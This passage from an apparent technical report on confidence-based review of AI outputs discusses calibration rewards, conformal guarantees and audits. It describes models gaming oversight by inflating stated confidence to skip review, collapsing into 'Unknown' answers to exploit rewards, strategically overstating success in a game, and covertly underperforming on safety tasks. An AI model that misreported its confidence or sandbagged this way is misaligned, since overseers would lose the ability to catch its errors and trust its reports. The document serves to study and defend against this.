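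They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has the expected score

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if $p>t$. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.2 points at $t=0.5$, where the penalty is 1, so it should answer. At $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 and the expected score is −0.6, so it should say "I don't know".

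This argument explains why models answer when they are unsure, but not why a confidence signal would be high. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one researcher's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates. The replies contained no sign of doubt, but checking whether the samples agreed would have flagged them. Guessing mostly harms rules that rely on what the model writes. It also produces confident errors on other signals when training concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers, as reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness can do.

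Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (late October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

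The rate counts wrong answers only as a share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so models with very different rates can give similar numbers of wrong answers. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest gives 5.9 wrong answers per 100 questions. One that answers 50% correctly and guesses wrong on 11% of the rest gives 5.5. But the second model declines 44.5 questions per 100, compared with 4.1 for the first, so its user knows where help is needed. The rate also doesn't show how confident the model was in its wrong guesses, so a developer still has to test whether another signal can detect them.

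### Adding a second signal

A second signal is useful if it finds errors among the outputs that the first one passes. The developer should test this on a labeled sample of high-confidence outputs. The second signal's overall AUROC doesn't show it, because both signals may find the same easy errors.

Combining several signals from one model gives uneven results. For Llama-3.1-8B, combining answer probability, agreement and P(True) reduced the share of errors that Xu and colleagues count as delusions to 16.7%, compared with 20.1% for the best single signal. For Qwen2.5-72B, the combination gave 33.9%, worse than the 23.4% for answer probability alone.

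A different model can help more. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. *HACK* found a similar pattern in slips on known facts. Two models shared only 9% to 16% of the slips that either made. But different models' errors aren't necessarily independent, and Afrin and Shihab cite several studies that found correlated failures across model families. A model also can't independently check another if one learned from the other's outputs.

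Xu and colleagues tested a simple version in which three other models checked each answer. Llama-3.1-8B got 288 of 1,000 TriviaQA answers wrong, 73 of them with high confidence. If people reviewed every answer that none of the other models confirmed, they would check about 273 answers and see 168 of the errors, but only 30 of the 73 confident ones. If they reviewed every answer that at least one model failed to confirm, they would see 61 of the 73, but they would also have to check more than half of the right answers.

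Looking up documents worked about as well on confident errors as on others. Giving three models 20 relevant passages per question reduced confident errors by 65% to 72% and other errors by 55% to 69%. But this result comes from looking up documents for every question. A rule that looks them up only when confidence is low, like the one Xie, Liu and Yao tested, would skip the questions where the model is confidently wrong.

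The best second signal therefore depends on which cause the audit turns up most often.

| Cause | Likely to expose it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Documents, a model with different training | More samples, self-evaluation |
| Slip on a known fact | The plain question, a probe | More samples from the same prompt |
| Unfamiliar input | Distance from training data | Agreement among similar models |
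| Error shared by all judges | Human ratings, an exact test | Disagreement, more judges |

The suggestions for slips and unfamiliar inputs have the least direct evidence behind them.

### Reviewing by stakes

Another option is to review every output where an error would be serious, however confident the model is. Suppose 2,000 of the 90,000 unreviewed outputs concern drug doses, and 44 of these are wrong, the same 2.2% error rate as in the rest. If each dosing error does 500 units of harm and each other error does 20, all the errors together do about 61,000. If reviewers caught every error, reviewing the 2,000 dosing answers would prevent 22,000 units of harm, or 36% of the total. Reviewing 2,000 of the other outputs at random would find just as many errors but prevent only 880 units.

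This works even when the confidence signal is useless, because the subject of the request triggers it. It does not cover the remaining 88,000 outputs, and it depends on recognizing the stakes in advance. A question about converting milliliters to teaspoons looks trivial if nothing indicates that the user is measuring medicine. The audit should also record how serious each error was, since a serious error in a supposedly harmless category shows that the categories need changing.

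### What the guarantees assume

*Conformal risk control* offers a mathematical limit on how many errors escape. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Conformal Risk Control*. The developer labels $n$ past cases and counts, for each possible cutoff, how many would have been both wrong and unreviewed. If $m$ is that number and $\alpha$ is the tolerated share, the method picks the lowest cutoff for which

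$$\frac{m+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

With 1,000 labeled cases and $\alpha=2\%$, the cutoff must let through no more than 19 of their errors. The expected share of future outputs that are wrong and unreviewed is then at most 2%. The rule in the first example, which let through 2,000 errors in 100,000 outputs, would just meet that target.

The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated. If many errors have very high confidence, the method raises the cutoff until reviewers see nearly everything. Past and future cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are random draws from the same source. The loss must also have an upper limit and never increase when the cutoff rises.

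Exchangeability fails when users start asking about something new, when attackers adapt to the rule, or when the developer retrains the model. It also fails if the labeled cases come only from reviewed outputs, because those were the uncertain ones. The developer therefore needs labels from random audits as well. The requirement on the loss can fail if tired reviewers change right answers to wrong ones. Even when every assumption holds, the limit applies only to the average, so an overall rate of 2% could mean 20% on a tenth of the outputs and none on the rest.

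Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can't safely learn from its mistakes because a single one may be irreversible. In each round it can act or ask a mentor what to do. They prove that without further assumptions, any method must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Under certain assumptions, however, the share of rounds in which their algorithm asks approaches zero over time, and so does its added risk compared with the mentor.

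Their algorithm asks for help when the current input is too far from every earlier input where the mentor took the action the agent is considering. It therefore responds to unfamiliarity, not to the agent's confidence. The proof assumes that the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, and that an action the mentor would choose for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one.

That second assumption is the hardest to satisfy with language. "Delete the old backup" and "delete the only backup" differ by one word, but the mentor's answer to the first could be disastrous for the second. A distance measure would have to place them far apart, and nobody knows how to ensure this for every such pair. The agent can also need to ask an enormous number of questions. If inputs vary in ten ways and the agent needs a separate example for each tenth of each range, there are ten billion combinations,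 and covering them may take longer than anyone will run the system.

A further limit is that the theory compares the agent with its mentor. An agent that matches its mentor is not safe if the mentor approves dangerous commands as often as Claude Code's testers did. The theory also assumes that the mentor replies before the agent has to act, which Waymo's cars could not count on during the San Francisco power cut.

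## Keeping models from gaming the signal

A model games its confidence signal when it learns to produce confidence scores that earn more reward or attract less oversight, without getting better at recognizing its errors. The model can learn this without planning to, because training strengthens any behavior that earns reward.

Gaming can arise in three ways. Training may optimize the signal directly, because it is part of the reward or the loss. Training may also favor high confidence indirectly, because reviewers look for errors only where confidence is low. Or a model may predict the consequences of its report and adjust the report accordingly. Experiments with small models have clearly shown that direct optimization can go wrong. The case for indirect pressure is mostly mathematical. Strategic reporting has appeared in an experiment, but the researchers had told the model what would be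 rewarded.

### Calibration rewards that pay for wrong answers

In the self-labeling example, directly optimizing agreement among a model's samples led the model to give the same answer to almost every question. Calibration rewards are safer because they depend on whether the answer is right, but they can also fail if calibration is weighted too heavily.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, and the reward subtracts $k$ times the squared error of the stated confidence $q$. RLCR is the case $k=1$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

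$$E=p\bigl[1-k(1-q)^2\bigr]-(1-p)kq^2.$$

For any positive $k$, this is highest at $q=p$, where it equals

$$E=p-kp(1-p).$$

The model can also give up by writing something that is sure to count as wrong, such as "Unknown", and stating a confidence of 0, which earns a reward of exactly 0. With $k=2$ and $p=0.25$, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.125, so giving up scores higher. With $k=1$, an honest attempt earns $p^2$ on average, so giving up never scores higher. If $k$ is above 1, giving up scores higher whenever $p<1-1/k$.

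| Weight $k$ | Honest attempt, $p=0.25$ | Honest attempt, $p=0.5$ | Honest attempt, $p=0.9$ | Giving up pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.81 | Never |
| 2 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.72 | Below 50% |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.54 | Below 75% |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give a general test. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Honest reporting is optimal if

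$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}<0$$

at every confidence level. The expected reward for honest reporting then rises with accuracy at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$, so the model gains from being right as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one with the same confidence. Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, a developer only has to check the lowest confidence. There, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

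With the weighted reward above, a right answer at zero confidence earns $1-k$ and a wrong one earns 0, so the wrong answer earns more if $k$ exceeds 1. RLCR uses $k=1$, so any increase in its calibration weight would make it gameable. A logarithmic reward is gameable at any weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as its confidence approaches 0. If the reward is $1+\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, a model earns more by giving up when its chance of being right is below about 65%. A developer can fix this by multiplying the logarithms by a small weight and not allowing confidences very close to 0. With a weight of $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, the lowest safe confidence is about 0.5%.

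### What gameable rewards did in training

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several of these rewards. One dataset was a version of HotpotQA with two of the source texts missing from each question, which often made the question much harder. The table shows percent accuracy after training.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
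| Correctness only | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 41.9 | 32.3 |
| With Brier term, $k=1$ | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 39.8 | 31.2 |
| With Brier term, $k=2$ | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| With logarithmic term, weight 1 | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Brier term only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On HotpotQA, the results closely match the theory. Doubling the Brier weight cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, where giving up more often earns a higher reward. The logarithmic reward, which makes giving up the better choice on more questions, did more damage. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

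The theory explains the two math datasets less well. On DeepMath, the model gave up on everything, although a model trained for correctness got 53% of the easy questions right and must have had a better than even chance on many of them. Giving up seems to have spread from questions where it was the better strategy to questions where it wasn't. On BigMath, by contrast, doubling the weight barely changed the model's accuracy, even though it had a low chance of success on many hard questions.

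The difference may arise because a model can't always reach the higher reward gradually. With $k=2$, the expected reward is lowest at $p=0.25$. A model that is right 40% of the time would lose reward by becoming slightly less accurate, and gains only if it gives up completely. Training can reinforce giving up only after the model has happened to try it. Tan and colleagues don't establish when a gameable reward leads to gaming, so a developer can't assume that a bad reward is harmless because one run went well.

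A model that has collapsed into answering "Unknown" to every question with a confidence of 0 has an ECE of 0, a perfect calibration score. Developers should therefore log accuracy and the share of non-answers alongside ECE. A developer may want the model to decline questions it would probably get wrong, as Kalai and colleagues propose with their confidence targets. In that case, the developer should choose the target deliberately, but the DeepMath result shows that the model may decline far more than the target implies.

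Passing the test doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. Tan and colleagues also tried a reward that punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence, with $f(c)=c$ and $g(c)=c+\ln(1-c)$. This should suit an effort rule, since an unnecessary review usually does less harm than a missed error. The reward passes the test, but accuracy on DeepMath fell to 33.1% on easy questions and 29.2% on hard ones. A likely reason is that trying hard questions brings little reward. At $p=0.4$, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.09, compared with 0.16 under RLCR and 0.40 when only correctness counts.

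### Training on confidence alone

The last row of the table used a reward that gives no credit for right answers. Its expected value for honest reporting is $-p(1-p)$, which is highest when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and it is much easier to make an answer certainly wrong.

The same thing can happen to a model that already answers well. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, had Qwen2.5-7B state its confidence before answering. They trained it on math, first for correctness and then only for calibration. The calibration reward was highest when the stated confidence matched the share of right answers among the model's samples for that question. The model can't reliably predict that share for a problem it might solve, but refusals all count as wrong, so it can get the highest reward by always refusing and stating zero confidence.

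The confidence reward rose during this stage while the responses became much shorter. In one example, the model had to find the $x$ that makes the vectors (2, 1) and ($x$, −1) parallel. It gave a confidence of 0.003 and wrote that it needed more context, although the question needs none and the answer is −2. An effort rule would at least have sent this response to a reviewer, but the reviewer would have had to solve the problem from scratch.

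Li and colleagues avoid the collapse by training both abilities together. The answer tokens receive only the correctness reward and the confidence tokens only the calibration reward, much as in the DCPO method of Ma and colleagues. Separating the rewards mainly helped confidence carry over to programming, which the training didn't include. ECE on programming was 0.15 with separate rewards and 0.23 with a single combined reward, and AUROC was 0.74 and 0.52. The separation doesn't seem to be what prevents collapse, because the combined reward gave slightly higher accuracy on math (52.8% against 49.9%).

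Separate rewards don't fully separate the two abilities. The same parameters produce both parts of the response, and in this format the confidence comes first, so a low number may make a refusal more likely. A separate adapter for confidence, like the one from Jenane and colleagues, avoids this.

### When reviewers check only uncertain outputs

Training can indirectly push a model to inflate its confidence even without a calibration reward. Suppose a reviewer checks low-confidence outputs and gives them a reward of 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong, while high-confidence outputs go unchecked and always get 1. If an output is right with probability $p$, low confidence earns $p$ on average and high confidence earns 1. Inflating confidence is therefore always optimal. The gain is $1-p$, so the pressure is strongest on the outputs most likely to be wrong.

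Now suppose auditors check a random share $a$ of the high-confidence outputs, and an error they find earns $-F$ instead of 1. High confidence then has the expected reward

$$1-a(1-p)(1+F).$$

This is less than $p$ only if

$$a(1+F)>1.$$

A 5% audit therefore needs a fine above 19, and a 20% audit needs one above 4. The condition is the same for every $p$. It also doesn't change if reviewers and auditors miss the same share of errors, because the model loses less by being honest when reviewers miss errors. But if auditors catch errors at only half the rate reviewers do, $1+F$ has to double, so a 5% audit needs a fine above 39.

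A large fine creates the opposite problem. Once $a(1+F)$ exceeds 1, the model earns more by reporting low confidence on everything, even an output that is 99% likely to be right. The developer can correct this by charging the model a small amount $s$ for each review. Low confidence then pays only when

$$p<1-\frac{s}{a(1+F)-1}.$$

With a 5% audit, a fine of 39 and a charge of 0.05, the model does best by asking for review when its chance of being right is below 95%.

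| Chance of being right | Low confidence, with charge | High confidence, no audit | High confidence, audit and fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.25 | 1 | −0.40 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 97% | 0.92 | 1 | 0.94 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel the size of the fine. If seven of eight answers earn 1 and an audit fines the eighth, the eighth has an advantage of −2.65 whether the fine is 1 or 39. A developer who relies on rare, large fines therefore has to leave out this division, as Tan and colleagues did in their experiments with Qwen models, or audit more outputs during training.

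This pressure matters most where people have to judge the outputs. In RLVR, an automatic check normally covers every answer, so even confident answers get checked. The risk returns when the check is incomplete, for example when a test suite covers only part of a program's behavior and human reviewers look at the rest only if confidence is low.

### Scoring rules when the report affects a decision

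Economists have studied a similar problem in forecasting. Suppose a manager asks an expert for the chances that projects A and B will succeed, starts the one with the higher forecast, and pays the expert more for a lower Brier score on that project. The expert believes the chances are 60% for A and 10% for B. If the expert reports them honestly, the manager starts A and the expected score is 0.24. If the expert instead reports 5% for A and still reports 10% for B, the manager starts B and the expected score is 0.09. The expert therefore expects to earn more by steering the manager to the worse project.

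According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), a manager who always picks the action with the best forecast can't guarantee truthful reports under any scoring rule. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) extends Othman and Sandholm's proof of this problem. When forecasts determine the action, no proper score can strictly reward accuracy about actions nobody takes. Here, the equivalent of an action nobody takes is an output nobody reviews.

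Choosing projects at random can restore the expert's incentive to forecast honestly. The manager gives each project some chance of going ahead, then divides the score by that chance. If project B has a 5% chance, the manager multiplies its score by 20. On average, the expert then earns as much for each forecast as if both projects had gone ahead, and so gains nothing by influencing the choice. The audit condition works in the same way. With a fine of 19, an error that auditors find lowers the reward by 20, from 1 to −19, which exactly makes up for the one-in-20 chance of an audit.

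*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that a manager who decides randomly must sometimes choose a project that looks worse. In an audit, randomness wastes only the checks that find nothing. The paper proposes scoring forecasts of something that can be observed whatever the manager decides. A developer could similarly score a coding agent's predictions about a quick test that runs on every program, though this helps only if the test reveals the errors that matter.

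The expert may also care which project goes ahead. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents scoring rules that encourage honesty even then. One way is to subtract what the decision is worth to the expert from their payment. This is hard to apply to a trained model, because nobody knows how strongly its earlier training favors avoiding review.

### A calibration reward with a bonus for autonomy

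Adding a proper scoring rule limits inflation but doesn't prevent it. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study a model that earns a Brier-based reward for accurate confidence and a bonus for acting without approval. Let $w_C$ be the weight of the calibration reward, $w_A$ the bonus and $r$ the confidence needed to act alone. A model whose true chance of success $p$ is below $r$ can inflate its report to exactly $r$. It gains $w_A$ and loses $w_C(r-p)^2$, so inflation pays when

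$$w_A>w_C(r-p)^2.$$

Suppose the bonus is 4% of the calibration weight and the cutoff is 0.9. Inflating confidence then raises the expected reward for any output with a true chance between 0.7 and 0.9, because $0.2^2=0.04$. The model would report 0.9 for all of these outputs and still report honestly on those below 0.7. With a much larger bonus, inflation would raise the expected reward at every confidence level.

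A developer who knows the size of the bonus can allow for it by raising the cutoff. To review outputs with a true chance below 0.7, for example, the developer might set the cutoff at 0.9. With inflation, exactly the outputs that should pass then reach it. Lovén and colleagues prove that a sharp cutoff of this kind is the overseer's best rule in the setting they model. But the cutoff can't be above 1, so the developer can review everything with a true chance below 0.9 only if the bonus is at most 1% of the calibration weight. In practice, the bonus may also be an unintended result of how people rate the outputs, and then nobody knows its size.

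Lovén and colleagues tested the idea on 100 math, factual and programming tasks. They sampled 32 answers per task from Qwen2.5-7B and measured confidence by average token probability. A program picked the answer that scored highest on calibration and clearing the confidence cutoff combined. Without a bonus for clearing the cutoff, this halved the Brier score compared with taking a single answer. With a bonus weighted four times as heavily as calibration, the Brier score was 41% worse than with no bonus. At a cutoff of 0.7, 65.8% of the chosen answers to hard tasks had confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% when the program had only one answer to choose from. The main tests gave the same results in two other model families.

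This is weak evidence about training. The program maximized a formula that included the bonus, so it was bound to favor answers above the cutoff, and the model learned nothing. The experiment shows that one model's answers vary enough in confidence for selection to exploit, but not how quickly reinforcement learning would start to exploit that variation.

Kumaran's experiments give some reason to expect that training could raise stated confidence this way. They linked stated confidence to a model's willingness to commit to an answer. Kumaran also shifted Gemma 4's activations in a direction specific to stated confidence, which changed how often the model later withheld answers. If stated confidence and that willingness share a mechanism, rewarding a model for completing tasks without help might raise its stated confidence even if the reward doesn't depend on it.

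### The Confidence Game

A model may inflate its reported confidence without any further training if it can see the consequences of the report. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested this with the open model gpt-oss-120b. In the game, a user can either do a task or pay an agent 0.10 to do it, and the agent keeps the fee even if it fails. Before the user chooses, the agent reports whether its chance of success is 85% or 15%. The user sees the result only after delegating. There are two rounds, so an agent that fails in the first may lose the user's trust in the second.

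The researchers told the model its true chance of success, so honest miscalibration can't explain any overstatement. The model claimed the high figure on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of those it would probably complete. Across 4,000 trials that varied the payoffs over time and the user's beliefs, the model often inflated its chance of success under nearly all conditions.

The experimenters had supplied the incentives, however. In the prompt, they listed the payoffs, told the model to maximize its own total, and described it as a "strategic" agent whose report didn't have to match the truth. So the model was doing roughly what it had been told. When its payoff estimates differed, it chose the option with the higher estimate in 95% of trials. The experiment shows that a model can work out when inflating its report would raise its payoff and will act on this in an assigned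 role, but not that it would adopt the same goal during ordinary work.

Some of the inflation may come from the agent's "strategic" role rather than the payoffs. For nine of the 25 combinations of user beliefs, the user distrusted the agent so much that no report could affect the agent's payoff. The model still reported high confidence on 38% to 53% of the hard tasks. It may have misjudged the user, or the word "strategic" may have been enough to cause the inflation. Testing the same payoffs without that word would help distinguish these explanations.

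The researchers also gave the model real multiple-choice math questions without telling it its chance of success. When they asked for its confidence directly, the average was 0.822 and its accuracy was 0.726, a gap of 0.096. Inside the game, the gap doubled to 0.192. Confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, since the difference in average confidence between them fell from 0.285 to 0.139. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.90, accuracy was 86.8% in the direct version and 74.0% in the game. A rule that reviewed only answers below 0.90 would therefore have skipped answers with about twice the error rate in the game as in the direct version.

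The game prompt was much longer and asked the model to reason about the user as well as the question, so part of the change could come from distraction. Wording also mattered in the version with known chances. For example, asking the model to predict the user's behavior lowered the rate of inflation by about 21 percentage points on a matched set of cases. The exact figures are specific to these prompts.

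Stated confidence can change even without payoffs, so a rise after a change of prompt does not prove that the model is acting strategically. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 30 models on ten tasks and found that prompts with cues about attitude raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the models' internal confidence.

Reputation alone doesn't keep an agent honest in the game. If users believed that every agent was honest, they would put a failure after a high report down to bad luck, since even an agent with an 85% chance of success sometimes fails. An agent could then bluff without losing trust. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round.

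The paper also estimates that a user who believed the model's reports would lose 68% of what honest reports would have gained them. Knowing exactly how the model inflates its reports would recover less than a third of this loss, because a high report no longer separates easy tasks from hard ones.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports related evidence about effort rather than confidence. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and did not disclose that it was doing worse work on the safety tasks.

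### Comparing the defenses

No single defense covers all three kinds of gaming.

| Defense | Direct optimization | Selective review | Strategic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward that can't be gamed | Yes | No | No |
| Separate frozen model | Yes, if kept out of the reward | Partly | Mostly |
| No gradient through the signal | For losses only | No | No |
| Random audits with fines | Only as a check | Yes | If audits are unpredictable |

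Any model that trains on its own confidence should start with a reward that can't be gamed, such as RLCR, which needs no labels beyond those that mark answers right or wrong. But Lovén and colleagues prove that adding any reward that varies with the reported confidence stops honest reporting from being optimal for every $p$. Using RLCR and then rewarding the same model for avoiding review therefore removes the protection against gaming.

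A separate model that isn't rewarded for letting outputs through can supply the confidence instead. It needs enough information about the answering model's ability, and even small errors matter near the cutoff for review. Suppose true chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the separate model's estimates are typically off by 0.1. These errors worsen its Brier score by only 0.01, but about 4% of all outputs wrongly skip review.

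Freezing the separate model stops it from changing along with the model it judges, but its knowledge goes out of date. Li and colleagues tested two such predictors on their 7-billion-parameter model after training on math. A probe on the model's activations had an ECE of 0.12 on math but 0.71 on programming. A small language model that saw only the question had an ECE of 0.24 on math and 0.29 on programming, while the jointly trained model's confidence had an ECE of 0.10 and 0.16. However, the probe ranked math answers better than the jointly trained model did, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.71, so it may be the better choice for a fixed review budget on familiar tasks.

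The separate, frozen model's score should stay out of the answering model's reward. Otherwise, training will favor answers that the frozen model overrates, as happens with reward models. Even with the score left out, if only low-scoring outputs are reviewed and review affects the reward, the answering model still earns more reward by writing in a style that the frozen model scores highly. This is harder than changing a stated confidence number, but it is possible, so audits are still needed.

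When confidence sets a training weight, the simplest precaution is to stop the gradient through that weight. Suppose there are two possible tokens, the right one has probability $q$, and the loss is $-\ln q$ multiplied by the entropy, which is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the gradient flows through the entropy, training may reduce the loss by making the model certain of the wrong token.

| Probability of the right token | Entropy weight | Weighted loss |
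|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| 0.18 | 0.68 | 1.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

Below about 0.18, the weighted loss falls as the model gets worse. If the software treats the weight as a constant in each update, the update always raises the probability of the right token. This may make training less effective, because most of the ACPO method's advantage came from letting updates act through its uncertainty measure. Treating the weight as a constant also doesn't prevent gaming in reinforcement learning, where a reward can reinforce a written confidence figure without any gradient passing through it.

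Audits are the only defense in the table that produces evidence about whether the others work. They also take the most work, because people must check outputs that are mostly right. The penalties require care with the training algorithm. A model that can tell which outputs will be audited can report its confidence honestly on those and misreport it on the rest, so auditors should choose outputs after the model has reported its confidence, using nothing the model can see or influence.

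A simpler precaution against strategic reports is to ask for confidence in a separate prompt that doesn't mention the consequences of the answer. In the Confidence Game, asking directly gave a much smaller gap than asking within the game. But a separate prompt only hides the incentive. If reporting low confidence has led to lower rewards throughout training, the model may overstate its confidence in any prompt.

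### Signs of gaming

A cluster of scores just above the cutoff, like the one in Lovén and colleagues' experiment, can reveal gaming before audits have collected many errors. The developer can plot a histogram of the scores at each checkpoint and, if a cluster appears, train a copy of the model with a different cutoff. If the cluster moves to the new cutoff, the effort rule is causing it.

Another check compares the model's stated confidence under three prompts of similar length. The first mentions no consequences, the second says that answers below 80% confidence go to a reviewer, and the third says that answers above 80% do. A model that reports honestly should give about the same figures under all three. If its confidence rises under the second and falls under the third, it is responding to the consequences and not only to the wording.

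Neither check can rule out inflation that no longer depends on the prompt or the cutoff. Ruling it out requires comparing stated confidence with the share of answers that are right. By a bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 600 labeled outputs with similar stated confidence are enough to detect inflation of 10 percentage points, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at most a 5% chance of a miss. Detecting inflation of 5 points takes about 2,400. The labels must come from a random sample that includes outputs that would otherwise go unreviewed.
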